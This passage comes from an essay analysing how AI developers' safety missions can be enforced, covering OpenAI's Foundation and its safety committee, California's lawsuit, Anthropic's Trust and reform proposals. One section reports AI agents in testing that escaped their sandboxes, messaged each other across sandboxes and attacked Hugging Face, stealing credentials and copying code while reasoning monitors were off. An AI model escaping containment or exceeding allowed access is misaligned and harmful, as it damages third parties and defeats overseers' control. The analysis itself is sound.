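Some evidence suggests that the SSC uses its powers. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is one of the few public signs that a body with a duty to OpenAI's mission has slowed the company down, though he gave too little detail to show which models were involved or how serious the problems were.

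It is less clear that the committee can find problems by itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. When a lawyer at the trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group "ensures safety". The researchers and the models are indeed in the Group. But the memorandum gives a Foundation committee final authority on safety, and a committee that depends entirely on the company for information may not know when to use that authority.

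Even as a grantmaker, the Foundation started slowly. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum was about 0.5% of its stake, then worth nearly $200 billion. If the Foundation had followed the 5% rate that applies to private foundations, it would have spent about $10 billion.

#### The critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published about a year after the restructuring, is much harsher. It appears to come from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the Economic Security Project describes such a letter from the coalition. The coalition's letter asked Bonta to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether the Foundation's governance was independent enough. The report card is therefore advocacy by people who want Bonta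 to reopen the agreement.

The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also listed business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders have a personal stake. For example, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The report card calls the contract part of a pattern of self-dealing, though the directors could defend it by showing that it was fair.

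Some of the report card's claims about safety go too far. The report card says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped all references to safety from the mission statement on its 2025 tax form. This is a worrying sign of OpenAI's priorities, but the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate, which a tax form cannot amend. The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the details it gives cover roughly two years. Finally, it says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, when the memorandum actually requires the Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the committee lacks staff, its own board can demand them, which makes the shortage harder to excuse.

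### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI had been using the agents to test how well experimental models could hack, and they had escaped the isolated environment where they were supposed to stay.

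OpenAI had seen warning signs. In May one of its teams noticed that agents from separate sandboxes were exchanging messages. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It did not learn that its agents were responsible for the attack until after Hugging Face disclosed it.

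The incident exposed a gap in the attorneys general's conditions. The SSC's best-known power is to halt the release of a model, but these models did harm before OpenAI released them. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could have required safer testing if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not made clear whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterward that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

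Not For Private Gain rated as potentially broken the promise that the Group's directors would consider only the mission on safety questions, partly because of this attack. The evidence for that is weak so far, because the promise covers what the directors consider, and staff made most of the decisions that have become public. A company can run a careless test without its directors ever weighing the risk against profit.

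### California sues

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Drecksler (2026), relaying a Politico report, wrote that Bonta was also watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

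Bonta sued on November 16 in the San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes others, including some on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

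The complaint's caption cites two California laws, neither of which is a charity law. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unfair competition, which includes unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The complaint's opening paragraphs describe OpenAI as a "leading artificial intelligence business" and do not mention its charitable mission or the memorandum.

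In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with Bonta's office.

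Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. But that does not answer the claims that OpenAI misled people about its own controls and carried on after clear warnings.

### Why not charity law?

In September 2025, Bonta told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to be safe. Fourteen months later, he sued over safety but listed no charity law in the complaint's caption. His office has not publicly explained the choice in detail, but several reasons are plausible.

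Deception is probably easier for Bonta to prove than a breach of duty by the Foundation's directors. To prove deception, he can compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what happened. To prove a breach, he would have to find out what the directors knew and why they acted as they did, and they could rely on the business judgment rule. He would also need documents about the board's decisions, and he complains that OpenAI has given him very few documents of any kind.

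Remedies may also have mattered, because the memorandum has no penalties, whereas the complaint seeks civil penalties and an order to fix the danger. But a fine on the Foundation would come out of money meant for the public, so it would make more sense for the Group to pay.

Business law also applies to companies that have no charity behind them, so a ruling that careless AI testing is a public nuisance could apply to any developer in California. A ruling on the Foundation's duties would apply only to OpenAI. Other states have made similar choices. Florida sued OpenAI and the Foundation in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public. Its claims included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reported. More than a dozen had joined a separate investigation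 led by Alabama, according to Drecksler. Most of these states have no special authority over a Delaware charity based in California, but they can all protect their own consumers.

A less flattering explanation is that a charity claim would have drawn attention to Bonta's agreement with OpenAI. He had approved the company's structure because of its safety provisions, and OpenAI's lawyers could have asked what his office had learned at its regular meetings with the company. There is no public evidence that this influenced him, and the other reasons are enough to explain his choice.

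He did have at least one promising claim under the memorandum. OpenAI had agreed to give his office "timely information about its operations" in connection with those meetings. If OpenAI withheld what it knew about agents escaping their sandboxes, it may have broken that promise. He would not have to prove anything about its directors' motives to make this claim.

Bonta can still bring a case under charity law. The memorandum reserves all his rights, and California gives him ten years to enforce a charitable trust. The current lawsuit could also produce the evidence he lacks. If OpenAI's internal records show that the SSC knew about the escapes in June and let the tests continue in order to protect a release date, he would have a much stronger case that its members put that date ahead of the mission. If the records show that nobody told the committee, he could ask why the Foundation's directors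 had not made sure it would be informed.

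## Which promises by AI developers could be enforced, and by whom

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general reviewed its structure or attached conditions to it. Its founders knew that a public benefit corporation's charter would let directors consider the public's interests but would not make them accountable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges. They therefore created a trust to choose some of the directors.

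### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five trustee seats, and trustees must have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single share, called Class T, which pays no dividends. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that four of the seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

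The Trust cannot choose its board majority alone. Ortutay explains that it elects three of the seven directors and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the trustees lost confidence in the whole board, they could replace three directors but would need the founders' help to replace a fourth. The Trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

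The seven founders have a special share of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, no matter how many shares the company sells to the public. It lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust give the public no way to enforce them. As Anthropic described the trust agreement in 2023, the company could enforce it, and so could stockholder groups that had held a large enough stake for long enough. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

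Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, calls this last power a kill switch. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says it makes the arrangement workable because trustees who fear removal will not push investors too far. But he said this in June, before the company published its plans for the founders' share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people best placed to overrule the Trust are those who run the company, whom it exists partly to check.

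Outsiders could not read Anthropic's trust agreement for three years. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, was still asking the company to publish it. Anthropic filed it with the registration statement later that month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Other documents are still partly secret. For example, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much funding the board would put at risk by delaying a product.

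### xAI and the freedom to leave

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. It gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still pending in a California court. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, xAI held no charitable assets, so it owed the public nothing when it gave up its benefit corporation status.

Anthropic would find it harder to do the same. The founders' share could be enough to win the stockholders' vote unless the certificate requires a larger majority. But the board must propose the change first, and directors chosen by the Trust could refuse. That ability to refuse may be the most valuable protection the Trust provides. At OpenAI Group, any change to the mission needs the Foundation's written approval.

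### A release against advice

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is unusually good at breaking into the computers that run water systems. Its safety body advises the board to delay the release for three months while engineers fix the problem. A rival is about to release a similar model, so the board votes to go ahead. Six weeks later, criminals use the model to cut off a city's water.

The city could sue for its own losses under ordinary law, whichever company made the model. The outcome of any attempt to enforce the developer's mission, however, depends on the company.

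#### The OpenAI Foundation

At OpenAI the advice would come from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of the Foundation's board and can order a halt. If the SSC ordered a halt and the company released the model anyway, an attorney general would have a simple case, because the judge would only need to compare the date of the order with the date of the release.

Advice is much weaker evidence. The attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors breached their duties by allowing a release they had the power to stop. The directors would rely on the business judgment rule and argue that the public was better off with OpenAI's model than with the rival's. The attorney general could reply that most of them had a conflict of interest because they also sit on the company's board. A director who had voted against the release could probably sue too, at least if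 other judges follow the ruling in *Musk v. Altman* that California's rules on charity lawsuits apply to OpenAI.

#### OpenAI Group PBC

On safety issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, so minutes that recorded a discussion of lost sales would be strong evidence of a breach. Without such a record, a plaintiff would struggle to prove the directors' reasons.

It is also unclear whether the statutory safe harbor would protect them. The Delaware Code's *§ 365 — Duties of directors* limits the safe harbor to a decision "implicating the balance requirement", and directors who may consider only one interest are arguably not balancing anything. No court has ruled on this. Without the safe harbor, the ordinary business judgment rule would still protect them.

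The OpenAI Foundation owns enough stock to sue, but it would be suing a board that includes most of the Foundation's own directors. It could more easily remove the people responsible. California's attorney general could also go to court under his agreement with OpenAI.

#### Anthropic

No outside body has the power to halt a release by Anthropic. Suppose the trustees advised the directors to delay one because it was dangerous. The directors could lawfully weigh the danger against the sales they would lose by waiting. If they read and discussed the advice before rejecting it, the advice would help them in court, because it would show that they had informed themselves.

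The trustees themselves almost certainly could not sue over the balance, because their one share is worth far less than the law requires. They could, however, remove the three directors that only they elect. Another stockholder could sue, but would have to overcome the safe harbor.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Serve the charitable mission | Consider only the mission on safety and security | Balance the mission, stockholders' returns and the interests of people affected |
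| Who may sue | AGs, a dissenting director, perhaps a donor | Stockholders with 2%, including the Foundation; California's AG under the memorandum | Stockholders with $2 million of stock |
| How a judge would review the decision | Business judgment rule, unless the directors had a conflict | Safe harbor or business judgment rule | Safe harbor |
| Possible result | Order to withdraw the model until the SSC has reviewed it | The same order, or the Foundation replaces directors without going to court | Order to reconsider, or the Trust replaces some directors |
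| Plaintiff's chances | Good if the SSC ordered a halt, otherwise poor | Fair if records show that directors weighed sales, otherwise poor | Very poor if the directors discussed the advice |

None of these orders would restore the city's water or undo the attack. A plaintiff who learned in advance that the directors would vote to ignore a safety warning could ask for an injunction, but directors rarely disclose such plans, so the plaintiff would probably need a source inside the company.

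### What it costs to become a plaintiff

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November 2026 IPO, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). At that price, 2% of the company would cost about $30 billion. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which raised the cost of a 2% stake to about $35 billion.

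Because Anthropic's shares now trade on a national exchange, a plaintiff needs to own only $2 million of them. At the first day's closing price, that was about 20,600 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company. Stockholders can also combine their holdings, so 200 people with $10,000 each would be enough. They would probably need to have owned the shares when the board made the decision, which would prevent an activist from buying shares afterward in order to sue.

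OpenAI Group had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, so its stockholders still needed the full 2% to sue. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth nearly $200 billion in the spring of 2026, which implies that the whole company was worth about $770 billion. At that value, a 2% stake would cost around $15 billion. Few stockholders own that much, and those who do, such as Microsoft, invested to make money from OpenAI's products. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall to $2 million for its stockholders too. The Foundation issues no stock, so nobody can gain the right to sue it by buying shares.

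Going public has therefore made it much easier to sue over Anthropic's duty to balance, but no easier to enforce that duty. The people who can now afford to sue include Anthropic's employees, many charities, and investors who think the company spends too much on safety.

### A delay that costs money

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Investors could object to the delay, since no incident had forced it.

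A six-week launch delay could cost Anthropic considerable revenue. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or almost $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits, so it will not lose the full six weeks of revenue. But if launching later eventually cost it even a tenth of that six-week total, stockholders would bear the loss of about $775 million in sales.

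Suppose a group of stockholders sued Anthropic's directors for approving the delay. Their first difficulty would be that the directors' duty expressly includes the public benefit, so the statute allows the board to give up money for safety. The founders of craigslist lost in court partly because they admitted putting the community ahead of profit, but Anthropic's directors could admit the same thing without conceding a breach of duty.

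The stockholders would then have to overcome the safe harbor. After the first Delaware ruling on PBC directors, the MPower case, Simmerman and colleagues concluded that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". A six-week pause to improve security easily qualifies. The founders on the board would also lose money. Each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares, worth some $23 billion at the first day's closing price, so it is hard to argue that they were careless about the company's value.

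Public stockholders could not vote the directors out either. Their shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and the Trust chooses three directors without a vote by the other stockholders.

An ordinary company's directors would probably win this case too, by arguing that a safer product is worth more in the long run. The PBC form would matter more if Anthropic permanently abandoned a profitable model because it was too dangerous. At OpenAI Group, the stockholders' case would be even weaker, since the directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' losses when deciding safety questions.

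The stockholders might have a stronger claim based on what Anthropic told them before they bought shares. Mowshowitz understood the registration statement to mean that the company would not slow down frontier development on its own. If buyers could prove that Anthropic had already decided on the delay, and that the delay mattered to the value of the shares, they could sue under federal securities law, where the PBC safe harbor would not apply. Both would be hard to prove, and a six-week delay may be too short to matter to the shares' value.

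The law thus protects the board that delays a model and the board that releases it against advice for the same reasons.

### Public statements about safety

A developer's statements to the public can be easier to enforce than its charter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can act against a company without owning its stock, even if the company has no public mission.

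Whether a statement can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock offering, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. Similarly, no investigator could establish that a promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity was false. But if a company said that outside experts test every model for two weeks before release, an investigator could check this by asking for the experts' names and the dates of their work.

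In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law. But the investigation has already achieved more than any lawsuit over a PBC's mission, since Anthropic has warned that it could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

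As in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the government can check whether a developer's conduct matches its statements without deciding how safe an AI model should be.

This is also the main weakness of the approach. A company that truthfully says it tests its models for one afternoon deceives nobody. Developers who see rivals punished for specific claims may make their own claims vaguer, which would leave the public knowing less than before. Commercial pressure limits this to some extent, since hospitals and banks usually want specific assurances before they let an AI model handle their records. But those customers mostly care about their own data, and may never ask whether the model could help someone attack a water system.

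### Proposals to make missions enforceable

#### Measurable commitments

A company could translate its mission into promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a step in this direction. It assesses the company under five headings, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and includes figures such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people have found with Claude's help. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. But these figures don't commit Anthropic to future results, and it would breach no duty if next year's count of flaws were zero.

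An enforceable commitment would be more like HCA's promise to spend $450 million on hospitals in Kansas City. A developer could promise in its certificate not to release a frontier model until outside testers have had it for 30 days, and to pay a fixed sum to a named charity if it breaks the promise.

The best argument against such promises is that they go out of date. A test that is demanding this year may be trivial next year, and a company can keep its promise to the letter while the danger comes from something the promise doesn't cover. Los Angeles, for example, has kept within its limits at Mono Lake for decades, but the lake is still nine feet too low. A promise about procedure, such as the 30 days, should last longer than one about test scores, but someone would still need the power to revise it.

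#### A named enforcer with money

The Kansas City foundation won because it had a contractual right to sue and could afford more than seven years of litigation. An AI developer could give an independent charity a similar right, along with an endowment for lawyers and technical staff. The stock listing makes part of this cheap, because a charity with $3 million of Anthropic's shares would still hold enough to sue over the duty to balance if the share price fell by a quarter.

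Some charities already own Anthropic stock, but not all of them would make good watchdogs. Rijo found that two have given Amodei an irrevocable right to vote their shares.

Nobody supervises the enforcer, which might sue to attract donations or because its directors favor a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had used his claims to harm a rival, and a permanent enforcer with a large endowment could do more damage than one donor. The agreement could reduce the temptation by allowing the enforcer to seek only court orders and sending any money to another charity. It could also let the attorney general replace an enforcer that abuses its position.

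#### Independent directors

A company can also reserve some board seats for people whose job is to protect the mission. Fried and Idan Reiter have made the most developed case against doing so, and they call the danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion. Unilever then gave the Israeli business permanent rights to the brand, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and later spun off its ice cream businesses.

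Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. The directors worried about safety lost their seats, and he thinks safety at the company suffered as a result. He told Gioino that guardians like these had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission".

This is a serious warning, but it rests on two failures. Unilever's shares may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to Israel. OpenAI's board lost mainly because the staff threatened to leave, and the board had given them little explanation for dismissing the chief executive. The SSC's chair says it has since delayed models at least twice without a revolt. This suggests guardians do better with a narrow power that everyone expects them to use than with the power to dismiss a popular chief executive.

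Fried prefers guardians whom investors can remove. Such guardians would be less likely to cause a disaster but likely to give in to investors when the mission became expensive, which is when the public most needs them.

#### Observers from a regulator

In *Musk v. Altman*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Teodora Groza (2026) argues that rules about AI products come too late, because companies make the most important decisions long before a product reaches the market. These decisions are about what to research, how much risk to accept and when to slow down. She also thinks that voluntary promises give way under commercial pressure. She suggests three remedies, from least to most intrusive: compulsory safety boards with independent experts, observers appointed by a regulator, and golden shares.

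The attack on Hugging Face supports her first point, because OpenAI's models did the damage during testing. An observer who had seen the warnings in May and June could have alerted a regulator before the attack in July. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as indicating that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company.

The objection to observers is that they may learn a lot without changing what the company does. People who work beside a company's staff every day can come to share their assumptions, and a regulator that cannot match the company's salaries may send someone who does not understand the work. The observer's presence could also help the company in court. HCA is defending itself in North Carolina partly by arguing that the attorney general's office knew how narrow HCA's promise was and let the sale proceed. A developer could likewise argue that the government's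 observer watched its tests and did not object. A law creating observers should therefore state that their silence does not count as approval.

#### Golden shares

A golden share gives a public authority a veto over certain decisions, such as the sale of a company or the release of a dangerous model. It would have solved the problem in the invented case, because the board would have needed the authority's consent to go ahead. The authority could use its veto without proving a breach of duty or waiting for harm.

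But a government with a veto can use it for its own purposes. It might block a model that helps its critics, or approve a dangerous one because the army wants it. Less extreme cases from charity enforcement also give some reason for concern. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a charity from selling a chocolate company when local jobs were at stake, and California's attorney general obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state. No single government represents humanity, but a golden share would let one decide for everyone. It would be safer, but slower, to limit the veto to a short list of decisions and require written reasons that a court could review.

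#### Duties in a statute

A legislature could impose the same safety duties on every developer, whatever its charter says. A company could then not escape these duties by changing its legal form, which is the problem xAI illustrates. Uniform duties would also help directors who want to be careful but fear losing business to less careful rivals.

The strongest objection is that a state or national law does not bind everyone in the market. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that competition from Chinese models, which may answer questions that American ones refuse, could lead American companies to rethink their safeguards. Strict duties at home might therefore move some customers to less careful developers abroad. This objection is stronger against burdensome duties than light ones. Requiring a company to keep its monitors running during dangerous tests, for example, is unlikely to drive its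 customers to Chinese models.

#### Should courts judge what benefits humanity?

Some critics would object to any of these proposals that ended with a judge deciding what is good for humanity. Judges have no special knowledge of the subject, and federal judges are not elected. Reasonable people disagree about whether a powerful new model will do more good by speeding up medical progress than harm by putting people out of work. Judges have declined to take on smaller questions than the benefits of AI. In the English schools case they declined to decide whether private education harms society, and in the American climate case they would not supervise a national energy policy.

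The critics are right about broad missions, because a court that could stop any product it thought bad for humanity would have more power over the economy than most legislatures would want to give it. Their objection is much weaker against specific promises. In a dispute over a promise of 30 days of outside testing, the judge would need to know when the testers received the model and when the company released it. The company would have already decided, when it made the promise, that testing serves humanity.

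If developers alone choose which promises are worth enforcing, they will tend to pick the ones they expect to keep. An attorney general can bargain for better promises, as two did with OpenAI, but only when the company needs something in return. Anthropic has already gone public without needing an attorney general to approve its structure, so any new duties would have to come from its founders, directors and stockholders, or from legislation.
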